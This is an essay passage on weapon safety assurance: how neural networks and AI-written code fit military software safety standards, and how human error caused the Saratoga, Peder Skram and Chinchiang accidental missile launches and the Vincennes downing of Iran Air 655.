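This method assumes that somebody specified what the software should do and that a reviewer can find the lines that do it. A neural network does not fit that assumption because its program is mostly a short set of arithmetic operations, which stay the same whether the network has learned to recognize aircraft or handwriting. The network stores what it has learned in millions of numbers that a computer adjusted during training. A reviewer can check every line of the arithmetic and still not know whether the network will mistake an airliner for a bomber.

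Engineers can still grade such a component, because the grade depends on what it controls, not how it was built. A network that can launch a missile with no chance of intervention is autonomous and has index 1, like any other such program. The standard then requires engineers to analyse the network's design and code, which is difficult. A presentation from the Naval Air Systems Command, NAVAIR (2021), reports that the Navy's ordnance safety office asked what such an analysis would mean for a neural network. According to the presentation, safety engineers and review board members knew that AI in a weapon affected safety but had no set of rigour tasks for it, while the sailors or soldiers using the weapon assumed that it was safe.

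Nagy, in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, written at the Navy's China Lake weapons centre, concludes that engineers can neither analyse a trained system by the existing methods nor test it exhaustively. Some arithmetic shows how far testing falls short. If a component fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below some limit, a tester needs enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent, which works out at

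n ≈ 3/p

The standard calls a mishap improbable when its chance is below about one in a million. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, which is harder to achieve than running them, because an enemy will try to show the network something it has not seen. Ordinary software would need as many trials if it were judged by testing alone, but a reviewer can also reason from its code.

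Engineers have proposed ways to fill the gap. Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*, sets out fourteen rigour tasks for AI across five stages of development. Completing these tasks can show that a team worked carefully, for instance in choosing and checking its training data, but it cannot prove that a particular error is impossible, as reading a simple program sometimes can.

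Whether the component keeps learning also matters. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) repeats the US aviation regulator's distinction between "learned" AI, which no longer changes once it is in use, and "learning" AI, which does. A board can review a fixed network, record the version and require another review after retraining. If the network keeps changing at sea, it is no longer the version the board approved. That seems reason enough to allow only fixed networks in a weapon.

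The method still works well for the parts of the system around the learned component. A key switch that breaks the ignition circuit works equally well against a false command from a neural network or a hand-written program, and a reviewer can check the switch without understanding the network. The same is true of a firing cutout or an exercise interlock.

But the count of remaining barriers can mislead when the person holding the key uses the network's output to decide. If the network labels an airliner as an attacking aircraft and the officer believes the screen and turns the key, the table still counts the officer's action as independent, even though the error came from the network. The action should count as independent only if the officer has other evidence, such as an IFF reply or an answer on the radio, and enough time to consider it. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for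 Research and Engineering has called it imperative to develop safety engineering further as autonomous systems and AI arrive. Better rules for deciding when a person is independent of the software would be a good place to begin.

### AI that writes the code

An AI tool that writes an ordinary program raises a different problem, because a person can read its output. A Pentagon instruction, "Accelerated Mission Software", took effect on 8 September 2026 and encourages developers to use such tools. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". The code must pass the same kinds of review and security testing as handwritten code, and a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, and developers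 remain fully accountable for the result.

These rules are reasonable, and the records could be valuable because engineers can find every program a model worked on if it turns out to make a particular kind of mistake. The weak point is the human approval. An AI tool can produce code much faster than anyone can read it carefully, so a reviewer facing thousands of lines and a deadline may approve them without checking them properly. The instruction would be stronger if it limited how much code one person may approve in a day.

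The instruction also makes reuse of existing software the default, according to MeriTalk, a government technology publication. Engineers have usually fixed many of the faults in code that has run for years. But the Department of Defense safety standard advises them to grade old functions again when those functions become part of a larger group of connected systems, since a program that was harmless before may control something dangerous there.

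### Using one safety review twice

Three weeks after the software instruction took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to get counter-drone systems into use faster. Under it, the services may not repeat a weapon's safety review for the same configuration and "use case" unless a material change has introduced a new hazard, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the Pentagon's announcement. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need.

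Officials must also treat delay as a risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that they must issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and give a signed explanation for every refusal. If an authority has not acted within 30 days, the requester must tell the secretary's office. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a corrected version of the memorandum, dated 5 November, requires officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction".

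There is a good case for much of this. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found more than 20 departmental documents governing the use of counter-drone systems in the United States and its territories, and some of their requirements contradicted one another. A second board that examines an identical weapon in identical conditions will rarely find anything new, and during its review the people the weapon would protect have to do without it. Sharing can also improve reviews. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that the Pentagon's counter-drone task force will keep a common store of hazard assessments and approved precautions. The Navy should therefore learn sooner about a fault that the Army finds.

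Suppose, for illustration, that a repeat review takes 60 days and the weapon would prevent one death in every 600 days of use. The delay would then lead to 0.1 additional deaths on average, so the review is worthwhile only if it has more than a one in ten chance of preventing a death from a hazard the first review missed. That chance is probably far smaller for the same weapon at a similar base, but it could easily be larger for a gun that moves from an army base to the deck of a ship, with aerials, ammunition and a helicopter close by.

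Much therefore depends on what counts as the same use case and who decides. The Navy's older practice of reviewing an existing gun again when it goes onto a new type of ship fits the memorandum's wording if officials accept that a new type of ship is a new use case. Software updates are harder to judge. An update that changes how a weapon classifies drones may change what the weapon fires at, but it leaves the hardware untouched, and a busy office could easily call it immaterial.

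Officials also have an incentive to approve. One who refuses must send a written explanation to a task force whose job is to speed things up, while one who approves apparently does not have to. The memorandum says it does not authorize compromises to the safety of the public or service members, but a reviewer with doubts but no proof will find it easier to say yes. Asking for a signed reason in both cases would add very little delay.

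Interim approval is the most defensible of the shortcuts because it limits how long people are exposed to a hazard that nobody has fully examined. Until the full review is complete, it would be safer still to apply a condition from the Mark 41, that the weapon cannot fire unless a person closes a switch outside its software. This might take too long for a gun defending against a fast drone at close range, but for most slower targets it would add a second or two.

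## Three accidental missile launches: Peder Skram, Saratoga and Chinchiang

A manual switch is a safeguard only if the person closing it knows what it will do. Crews practise missile attacks on the consoles they would use in war, over the same telephone circuits, and sometimes with live missiles still in the launcher, so a drill can look almost the same as a launch until the last step. Three ships launched missiles when their crews meant only to practise or test: the Danish frigate Peder Skram in 1982, the American aircraft carrier USS Saratoga in 1992 and the Taiwanese patrol ship Chinchiang in 2016. In the Saratoga's launch, the best documented of the three, the missile crew had asked for and received permission.

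### USS Saratoga: a drill that nobody announced

In the autumn of 1992 the carrier Saratoga was in the Aegean Sea for a NATO exercise called Display Determination, with no real threat in the area. The ships formed two multinational teams, Brown and Green, which would hunt each other and make simulated attacks while Brown tried to land troops on the Turkish coast. The Saratoga was on the Brown team and the Turkish destroyer Muavenet, a former American ship from 1944, was on Green. On the night of 1 to 2 October the Muavenet was about three miles off the Saratoga's port side.

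The Naval Safety Command (formerly the Naval Safety Center) has published a minute-by-minute account based on the Navy's court of inquiry. At about 20:30 the officer in charge of the combat direction center (a carrier's combat information center) set up a simulated Sea Sparrow attack on three Green ships. The Sea Sparrow is a short-range missile built mainly to shoot down aircraft and other missiles. The captain and the battle group commander approved the plan, according to an appeal court's opinion in a later lawsuit, *Aktepe v. United States* (Black, 1997). Nobody woke the missile crew for another three hours, and in that time the officer did not make sure that everyone knew the attack would be a drill.

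Just after 23:30 the tactical action officer telephoned the crew's supervisor, who woke two petty officers. They slept in their workspace at the aft missile mount because the ship was short of bunks. The supervisor's words made one of them think at first that it was a drill, but they had never had an unplanned missile drill in the middle of the night. At 23:38 the tactical action officer rang again, told the supervisor to hurry and threatened to call air defence over the ship's loudspeakers. The supervisor then woke two more men and passed on the urgency. Either call could have been used to let all four men know that this was a drill.

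At 23:45 one of the men sat down at the target acquisition console, in the same room as the officers running the drill, but nobody briefed him. The tactical action officer told him to "take" three tracks, a term from real engagements. The ship's weapons coordinator relayed the orders, and neither of them ever used the word "exercise" to him. His headset was missing, and it took about five minutes to find another. Meanwhile a lieutenant telephoned the two men at the mount and told them to pick up surface targets, so urgently that they thought the attack was real. The battle group's orders required ships to man this console around the clock, but the Saratoga's own rules did not. An operator on watch all evening would have known about the exercise.

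At 23:53 the console operator asked for permission to "arm and tune" the missiles. He and the two men at the mount had learned that crews use those words only when they may actually fire. The weapons coordinator passed the request to the tactical action officer, who agreed. Neither officer understood the phrase, and either could have stopped the launch by asking what it meant.

When the order reached the mount a minute later, the radar operator there asked, "Is this the real thing?" The console operator replied, "Yes, this is real world", without checking with either officer. The question was the best chance that night to prevent the launch, because the officers knew the answer and were in the same room as the console operator.

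One of the men at the mount then set the launcher's switches to "arm" and turned its plugs from "safe" to "operate". He could hear jets on deck getting ready to take off, which made the attack seem more real. The switches and plugs were physical barriers to a launch, and a simulated attack didn't require changing them. The ship had no set procedure for checking the launcher before a drill, so nobody noticed the change.

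At 00:02 the tactical action officer asked how soon the crew would be ready, and the console operator answered that the mount needed 45 seconds. The order "free and take" came a minute later. The firing operator at the mount pressed the "firing authorized" button, selected two missiles and announced that he was preparing to fire. The officers could not hear him because he was speaking to the console operator on a separate circuit. Only the console operator, who was expecting a launch, heard this last warning, and he acknowledged it. The missiles left at 00:04:41 and 00:04:43. When the console operator reported the launch to the officers, the response was "What do you mean, birds away?!"

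The missiles hit the Muavenet 17 seconds after launch. They killed five men, including the captain, Commander Kudret Güngör, and seriously injured 13. A Turkish naval tanker is now named after Güngör (Yaylali, 2025, *Lest We Forget*). Turkish and American crews put out the fire before it reached the ammunition and 650 tonnes of fuel, according to *Amerikan Uçak Gemisi Saratoga’nın Muavenet Muhribini Vurması* (Korkmaz, 2023), a study of how the Turkish public saw the accident.

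### What the inquiry found

The court of inquiry blamed poor training and missing procedures, and found that the firing operator had made no error. It described him as little more than the "trigger". He could not tell from his own equipment whether a track was friendly or hostile, and the console operator was the only person in the combat direction center he could talk to.

That single link also explains why the radar operator's question did no good. It went to the man who had given the order and shared the false belief behind it. If the operator had had a line to the tactical action officer, the same question would have ended the drill.

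All four officers directly involved were on their first tour as part of a ship's company. Only the weapons coordinator had attended the school for tactical action officers, which had not taught the firing sequence. No Navy school accepted responsibility for teaching carrier crews how to use such weapons, so each ship worked out its own methods. The Saratoga's operations department had nevertheless won an award as the best on any East Coast carrier, and an inspector had ranked the ship's combat direction center first among the carriers he had visited. Those assessments evidently did not check whether the officers and the missile crew used the same words to mean the same thing.

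The court recommended standard phrases for firing and for practice, a checklist for each in the missile's manual, and training in both for everyone concerned. A standard phrase is safe only if both the speaker and the listener know it. The petty officers knew exactly what "arm and tune" meant, but the officers who approved it did not, which made the phrase more dangerous than ordinary English. If the console operator had asked, "May we arm live missiles?", the tactical action officer would almost certainly have said no.

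The court also wanted crews to repeat orders back, which is good practice because it catches misheard words. But everyone on the Saratoga seems to have heard the words correctly, so the tactical action officer could have heard "arm and tune" repeated perfectly and learned nothing from it.

Which orders carry the extra word matters more. If a navy puts "exercise" in front of every drill order, an officer who forgets the word has, as far as the crew can tell, ordered a real attack. If it instead requires a special phrase for every real launch and bans that phrase from drills, forgetting it means that no missile is launched. American missile submarines use the second method, since their drills never include the statement that nuclear weapons are released. Using both methods would be better still. In a sudden air attack, a forgotten phrase could delay a ship's response by several seconds, so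 a surface crew would need to practise it, with the missiles disconnected, until it came easily.

Another recommendation was new equipment that would let the tactical action officer and the weapons coordinator stop a launch by objecting, a power called "command by negation". This would put them on the loop, but they could object only if they knew a launch was coming. On the Saratoga, they would have had no reason to object until the missiles were in the air.

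The Naval Safety Command reports that the Navy has since upgraded the hardware and introduced standard phrases and checklists. But people still relay orders between separate circuits in American gun and missile systems, and similar near misses continue. Five years before the Saratoga's accidental launch, in the same series of exercises, one of the ship's jets had accidentally shot down a US Air Force aircraft. Assumptions and informal communication were also primary factors in that accident.

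### The missile, the punishments and the lawsuit

On 3 October the Navy restricted the Sea Sparrow across the fleet. Crews were to remove certain components the system needed to fire, but commanders could keep it working on ships that needed it for self-defence (*NAVY RESTRICTS MISSILE SYSTEM*, The Christian Science Monitor, 1992). The Navy said it had used the missile for more than 17 years without a similar accident.

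The Los Angeles Times article *Navy Halts Missile Use in Wake of Turkish Deaths* called the decision a surprise, because the armed forces usually suspend a weapon when they suspect a technical fault, and early suspicion had fallen on human error. Removing a firing component from the launcher protects against both causes, because the launcher then cannot fire even if the crew misunderstands an order, but it also weakens the ship's defences. Officials expected to waive the restriction for the Saratoga itself if it went to help enforce a no-fly zone over Bosnia.

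Accounts of the punishments and compensation differ. Korkmaz writes that eight Americans received warnings, while the defence website 19FortyFive reports that four officers, including the captain, and three enlisted men received non-judicial punishment. Korkmaz says that the United States gave Turkey eight warships as compensation, while 19FortyFive mentions one frigate.

About 300 Turkish sailors sued the US government, with two claims for wrongful death and 299 for injury. In February 1997 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case as a "political question", one that the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. Judge Black reasoned that the court would have to decide how a reasonable military force runs a missile drill, and had no standard for doing so. It would also have to weigh the Navy's need to simulate battle, which might be a reason not to tell every member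 of a missile team that the firing was a drill.

That argument is weak in this case because the inquiry treated the silence as a failure to brief people, not as a training method. A navy can also surprise a crew safely by checking that the launcher's plugs are set to "safe" before waking them with a realistic alarm.

Black also worried that judges would have to decide whether the missile team should have demanded confirmation of its orders, and quoted an earlier ruling that obedience "must be virtually reflex". The Naval Safety Command draws nearly the opposite lesson and praises the two men at the mount for asking. For weapon safety, the Command's position is stronger, because a chain of five people who all obey by reflex offers no more protection than one person.

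Because of the ruling, no American court decided whether the drill had been negligent. A later court also dismissed a claim by the widow of a Taiwanese fishing boat's master after US forces accidentally killed him during a NATO counter-piracy mission (*Wu Tien v US*, opinion by Wilkinson). Foreign victims therefore have little hope of forcing changes through American courts, so pressure to improve drills has to come from navies and governments.

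### Peder Skram: the key in the captain's safe

On 6 September 1982, the Danish frigate Peder Skram launched a Harpoon anti-ship missile without the consent of anyone aboard. The ship was sailing from Aarhus to a NATO exercise in the Baltic with four Harpoons. Commander Henning Olsen, a missile expert visiting from the Naval Materiel Command, was testing the system after replacing several parts. According to Balsved's *Missile Incident at Lumsaas*, he had run such tests hundreds of times. The manuals stated that no missile could launch unless somebody put a special key into the control panel and turned it. The key was locked in the captain's safe.

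At 11:28 a Harpoon launched anyway. It flew 34 kilometres at low altitude, passing several merchant ships and a loaded car ferry, and cut power lines before it exploded in a holiday-home area at Lumsås. The blast destroyed four cottages and damaged about 130. A retired couple were at home 100 metres away, but the explosion injured nobody.

Investigators blamed Olsen, not the ship's captain. Olsen admitted he might have ignored some blinking lights that should have made him stop the test. The Navy's legal officer at first told him that the cause was technical and that he was not responsible. Within a week, the head of the Materiel Command had decided that the cause was human error. A commission court, a special judicial inquiry, then found that Olsen had departed from the manual, tested superficially and reacted irresponsibly to the signals on the panel.

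The same inquiry conceded that the Harpoon system had a "design weakness" but rejected the idea of a construction fault, according to *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om fjernelse af ukontrollable missiler* (Albrechtsen and Holmsgård, 1984), a motion by two left-wing members of the Danish parliament who wanted the missiles disabled. They cited a newspaper report that the West German navy had repeated the test eight times, following the instructions with the missiles disconnected, and that a connected missile would have launched each time.

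Folketinget's *Første behandling af beslutningsforslag nr. B 14* (1984) records parliament's debate on the motion on 29 March 1984. In it, another member quoted the German report as confirming that a missile nobody had selected could ignite even when the tester followed the manual. He also said he did not believe a ministerial answer that investigators had found a defective fuse and circuit board aboard the frigate. All of this reached the public through critics of the missile, so it calls for some caution. But the defence minister did not deny the German tests. He objected to the translation, saying that the German term meant a weak point in the design, not a fault.

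Olsen's conduct and the missile's design could both have contributed. A blinking light only warns a person to stop, while a key should keep the missile in its canister even if that person misses the light. The missile launched while the key was in a safe, so the key did not prevent every launch, and the crew had one barrier fewer than the manual described.

On 14 July 1981, technicians checking the missiles aboard the destroyer USS Coontz accidentally launched a Harpoon. Time reported that it flew towards the Caribbean island of St Croix and vanished. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, then told the US Navy that accidental launches were possible if crews did not follow the manuals precisely. Balsved says that the Danish Navy never learned of the incident and so did not change its procedures.

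On the day of the accident, the Danish Navy disconnected the ignition cables from all its Harpoons. By the end of 1982 it had fitted a locked strap over each socket so that nobody could plug a cable in by mistake, and it also revised the manuals. The minister told parliament that safety "in the broadest sense" had not been good enough. Albrechtsen replied that crews would reconnect the cables in a crisis, just when an accidental launch would be most dangerous, and got no clear answer. The objection is fair, because a ship that has to be ready to fight cannot leave its cables unplugged. But unplugging them does make routine tests much safer, and both accidental Harpoon launches happened during routine tests.

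Balsved's account of how the case against Olsen ended is hard to follow. In it, a second commission court again found Olsen responsible but reduced the charges "to almost nothing". The Danish government meanwhile took legal action against McDonnell Douglas, which settled for the amount the government had paid the cottage owners. Companies often settle without admitting fault, but the government would have had little reason to pursue the manufacturer if it had been convinced that Olsen was the sole cause.

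Testing a Harpoon remains risky. In April 2024, during a mandatory test aboard another Danish frigate, the Niels Juel, a Harpoon's booster rocket became active and the crew could not switch it off. According to Maritime Danmark's *Skibstrafikken i Storebælt frigivet på ny*, the Navy closed an area off Korsør to ships for several hours because the missile might have flown up to seven kilometres. The warhead was not armed, and the missile never left the ship.

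### Chinchiang: one petty officer, left alone

On the morning of 1 July 2016, the crew of the Chinchiang were preparing for a training test in Zuoying harbour, in southern Taiwan, when a junior petty officer launched a Hsiung Feng III supersonic anti-ship missile. The missile went through a fishing boat about 40 nautical miles away, killing its captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injuring three of his crew (Taipei Times, 2016).

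According to a court's account reported by Liberty Times, the crew had to plug in special connectors to test the missiles' circuits. The petty officer in charge had subordinates connect all four missiles, although he knew that two of them lacked the device used for testing. After the circuit test, he failed to notice that the control system was in "combat mode" instead of "training mode", and he left the room for five to seven minutes. The junior petty officer, alone at the console, practised the launch procedure, did not notice that two missiles were live, and pressed the button for one of them. After about two minutes in the air, the missile began searching for a target on its own.

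Other accounts divide the blame differently. According to Central News Agency (2016), the defence ministry's investigation found that the supervisor had set two missiles to combat mode and that the junior man was supposed only to enter target coordinates. Taipei Times quotes a vice admiral who said the junior man had accidentally connected unnecessary firing plugs. The court's version is probably the most reliable, since it did not come from the service whose procedures had failed.

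The ministry's investigation found that the junior petty officer ordered two missiles to fire and that a simulation device stopped one of them. The petty officer made the same mistake at the same console with both missiles, so the device explains why only one launched.

*Soldier fires missile without any supervisors present* (Central News Agency, 2016) reports that the Navy pointed to the supervisor's absence within hours of the launch. A second person might well have prevented the launch, but merely being in the room might not have been enough. According to the court, the supervisor had overlooked the mode setting before he left, so if he had stayed, he might have watched his subordinate press the button and seen nothing wrong. Two-person control aboard missile submarines has the same weakness when both people share a false belief. To be useful, the second person needs a separate task, such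 as going to the launcher and confirming that every connected missile has its test device.

Nobody could destroy the missile in flight. In *MND denies conspiracy theories regarding Navy missile fiasco*, the ministry explained that missiles carry a self-destruct mechanism only during formal exercises, and that this was a "test of training results". The crew therefore had less protection than in a formal exercise, although the test seemed less dangerous. The defence minister promised stricter rules for exercises (Ministry of National Defense, 2016), and the Navy now marks 1 July each year as its "Review Day" (Ministry of National Defense, 2018).

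### Consent without understanding

A word, a mode switch, a disconnected plug or a supervisor can keep a drill from becoming a real launch, but these safeguards are not equally dependable. People forget words or understand them differently, and they can leave a mode switch in the wrong position without noticing. A supervisor can leave the room or make the same mistake as the operator. A disconnected plug prevents a launch even if everyone aboard is confused. The Saratoga's missiles could not have launched with the plugs at "safe", and the Danish Navy chose the same kind of barrier when it removed its ignition cables.

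The first step in any drill should therefore be to go to the launcher and confirm that no live missile can receive a firing signal. The Mark 41's rule against mixing simulators with live missiles has a similar purpose. A ship in danger of attack cannot always disconnect its missiles to practise, but the Saratoga faced no threat that night and the Chinchiang was in its home harbour.

Consent is the only safeguard here that depends entirely on the officer's understanding. It prevents mistaken launches only if an officer is less likely to approve them than proper ones. An officer who thinks "arm and tune" is a harmless line in a drill will approve either kind, so asking for consent doesn't prevent the mistake.

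On the Saratoga, the tactical action officer's permission did harm. The court of inquiry found that it strengthened the console operator's belief that the attack was real, because he assumed that no officer would approve those words in a drill. Each man took the other's calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A request for consent should state plainly what is about to happen, including whether the missile is live and which ship it will hit.

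## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, Captain Will Rogers of the cruiser USS Vincennes turned a firing key, knowing that the missiles were live and which aircraft they would hit. But he mistook the aircraft for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack his ship. It was an Iran Air Airbus on a scheduled flight across the Persian Gulf to Dubai, and all 290 people aboard died.

The Aegis system aboard the Vincennes recorded the airliner's course, altitude and IFF replies second by second, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the American inquiry, could compare this data with what the crew had told one another. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Department of Defense, 1988), shows that the crew's statements differed from the data on several of the points that made the aircraft look dangerous.

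### Seven minutes

That morning the Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. According to the Department of Defense, gunboats had fired on the cruiser's helicopter at about 9:45 local time, and the two ships opened fire on the boats at 10:13. The crew had reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport, and there had been intelligence warnings of trouble around the 4 July holiday. USS Stark had been attacked less than 14 months earlier.

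- **10:17.** Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late. The cruiser's radar found it 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown – assumed enemy". The identification supervisor looked at the airline timetable.
- **10:19.** The ship began radio warnings on the military emergency frequency, and a minute later on the civilian one. Nobody answered.
- **10:20.** The identification supervisor saw a military IFF reply and announced a possible F-14. A round jammed in one of the ship's two main guns, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other. Books and loose gear fell in the combat information center.
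- **10:21.** The Vincennes told the force commander that it would fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. He agreed, but told the ship to warn it first. An officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.
- **10:22.** The aircraft reached 20 miles. Rogers held fire, because the ship had detected no radar signals from it.
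- **10:23.** At about 15 miles, an operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending.
- **10:24.** Rogers turned the key. Two missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet.

Rogers had known of a possible air threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire, and he had spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats.

### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

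| | Recorded by the ship's computers | Reported or remembered by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout: 11,230 feet at 16 miles, 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Track number | 4474 at first, then 4131 | At least one operator remembered the change |

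The crew's altitude reports were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. After that, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the officers, called out updates whenever there was a pause and ended up shouting. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have read out only the range, which was falling, and that his listeners mistook it for altitude, or that he might have confused the two figures on his own screen. One supervisor's memory of 7,800 feet came from the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell towards the sea.

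The IFF error is easier to trace. Only military aircraft reply in Mode II, while civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III. The identification supervisor's indicator picked up replies from a fixed range, which did not move with the selected aircraft. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and did not change the setting for almost 90 seconds as it flew on. A reply from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport could then have appeared on his indicator as if it came from the airliner. A layer of air near the sea was carrying radio signals unusually far, which made this more likely. The ship's intelligence linked code 1100 to Iranian F-14s, but Aegis itself never matched that code to the airliner.

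Operators aboard the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, saw the same aircraft climb to around 11,000 feet, and some concluded that it was an airliner. The frigate's captain judged that it was not a threat. His task was easier because he was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading for his ship, but his crew had also heard the Vincennes report it as an F-14.

The public heard the crew's version first. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. The aircraft had actually been climbing within the corridor at a lower speed.

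### A track number with a new owner

The Vincennes first shared the airliner's track with other ships as number 4474. The number then changed to 4131, and by 10:22 the number 4474 belonged to a different aircraft, 110 miles away. Anyone who then looked up the old number would have received an accurate, normal-looking altitude and speed for the wrong aircraft. If that aircraft was descending, an operator could have honestly reported that the airliner was descending.

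The Department of Defense report contains some evidence for this explanation. An operator aboard the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds at 10:22. The aircraft that then had that number was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 that the crew later reported for the airliner. But it was at 11,900 feet, and a single reading cannot show whether it was climbing or descending. The report does not record that the operator told anyone what he saw.

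Fogarty concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred on the data link, because no two aircraft had held the number 4131 at the same time. That does not rule out someone using 4474 after it had been reassigned to another aircraft. Such a mix-up is plausible, but the inquiry's evidence does not show that it happened.

The displays made any false report of a descent hard to catch. Rogers and his senior officers worked from four large screens, each 42 inches square, that showed tracks on a map but could not show altitude. To see altitude, they had to look down at a small readout that gave the current value as a number. To see a trend, an officer had to read the number, remember it, and read it again some seconds later. Rogers did not normally use his readout, since he thought his operators were better trained to read it. The large screens did show short labels that operators could attach to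 tracks, and at 10:20 an operator had labeled the airliner's track "F-14". The officers therefore saw the mistaken identification on the large screens but had to check the small readout for the evidence against it.

### People decided to fire

Although Aegis has automatic modes, the Vincennes fired its missiles on orders that people gave at the time. Writers who cite the shootdown as an early case of an autonomous weapon killing civilians are therefore wrong. The force commander agreed to the engagement, and Rogers ordered it and turned the key. The missile system supervisor then asked the ship's air warfare coordinator to confirm the order and, after he did, pressed a button marked "firing authorize". The only weapon the report lists in an automatic mode was a Phalanx gun, and its hold-fire control was on.

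People, not Aegis, mislabeled the airliner as an F-14. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* opened with the question of how such a complex network of radar and computers could have mistaken an airliner for a fighter. In his comments on the inquiry, Crowe said nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

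The shootdown does not justify taking people out of the firing decision, though. The computer had the aircraft's correct altitude and IFF code, but a person had labelled its track as an assumed enemy, and it was coming straight at the ship from Iran. An automatic rule that fired at any such track within 20 miles would have killed the same 290 people sooner, because Rogers waited until the aircraft was about half that distance away.

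### Stress and expectation

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the crew's memories differed so much from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit that belief. Once the tactical information coordinator had heard the F-14 report, he was sure that an attack was under way, and an attacking aircraft would be expected to descend.

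A little probability shows how much depended on two pieces of evidence. The odds that an aircraft is a fighter change with each new observation E:

new odds = old odds × P(E | fighter) / P(E | airliner)

Many of the signs that Rogers later listed were about as likely from an airliner as from a fighter, so they left the odds roughly unchanged. An attacking pilot would ignore radio warnings, but so would an airline pilot who was not listening or did not realize that the warnings were for him. The military IFF reply and the descent were much stronger evidence. If, for illustration, the crew began at even odds, and a Mode II reply was 20 times more likely from a fighter and a descent ten times more likely, the odds that the aircraft was a fighter would rise to 200 to 1. Both observations were false, and without them the odds would have stayed close to even.

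A crew's expectations also affect how likely it initially thinks an aircraft is to be military. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the force issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. To a crew used to those challenges, a suspicious aircraft was nearly always a military one. Yet ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas on the day of the shootdown, and over 1,000 airliners crossed the Gulf every week.

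Several people could have caught the error. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed on the petty officers' reports without checking them against the readout in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the inquiry. Rogers, the captain, had moved him from his usual post to a seat beside his own and had him speak for the ship on a busy radio circuit. A less experienced officer took the old post, and General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought this removed a double check. Three other watchstanders supported the report of a descent, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that belief independently, so their agreement may have added little evidence.

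The senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal and wrote the air warfare adviser a letter of censure. Crowe doubted that it had decided the outcome, because an unidentified aircraft nine miles away could still have attacked from 13,000 feet. He recommended withdrawing the letter, and the defence secretary withdrew it. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Crowe as saying that Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. On that reasoning, the crew treated the aircraft as hostile until proven otherwise, and a better altitude display would not have been enough to overcome that default in four minutes.

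### The captain's conduct and the ship's position

Critics fault the earlier decision to chase the gunboats. The encyclopedia article *Iran Air Flight 655* says that some analysts blamed Rogers for being overly aggressive, and that Iran considers the shootdown reckless and says American forces had repeatedly provoked Iranian forces. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had and that nobody aboard was negligent. Crowe went further and held Iran mainly responsible for the shootdown, for starting the gunboat fight and letting an airliner fly into it.

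Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in May 1989, arguing that the airliner had been in Iranian airspace, over Iranian waters. The cruiser's crew had told approaching aircraft that the ship was in international waters, but in 1992 Crowe, by then retired, acknowledged that it had been in Iranian waters. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to compensate the victims' families, so the court never ruled on who was at fault.

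By the time of the launch, the Vincennes had manoeuvred to within a mile of the centreline of Flight 655's airway, so an airliner following its normal route would have flown almost straight at the ship. Rogers counted the aircraft's steady approach as a sign of attack, although his ship's course had helped to produce it.

The United Nations' civil aviation body also investigated. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing* reports that it found only one of the radio challenges was specifically coded for the airliner, and that the Vincennes could not listen to the pilot's conversations with air traffic control. Fogarty had also called the warnings ambiguous. They addressed an "Iranian F-14" or an "unidentified aircraft" and gave a course and speed. The pilot was busy climbing and talking to controllers, and he probably was not monitoring the emergency frequency.

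These explanations are more compatible than one would expect from the arguments over blame. The ship's course put it under the airway, a misplaced IFF setting led the crew to mislabel the airliner, their expectations led them to keep the label, and the displays made the evidence against it hard to notice.

### Testing better displays

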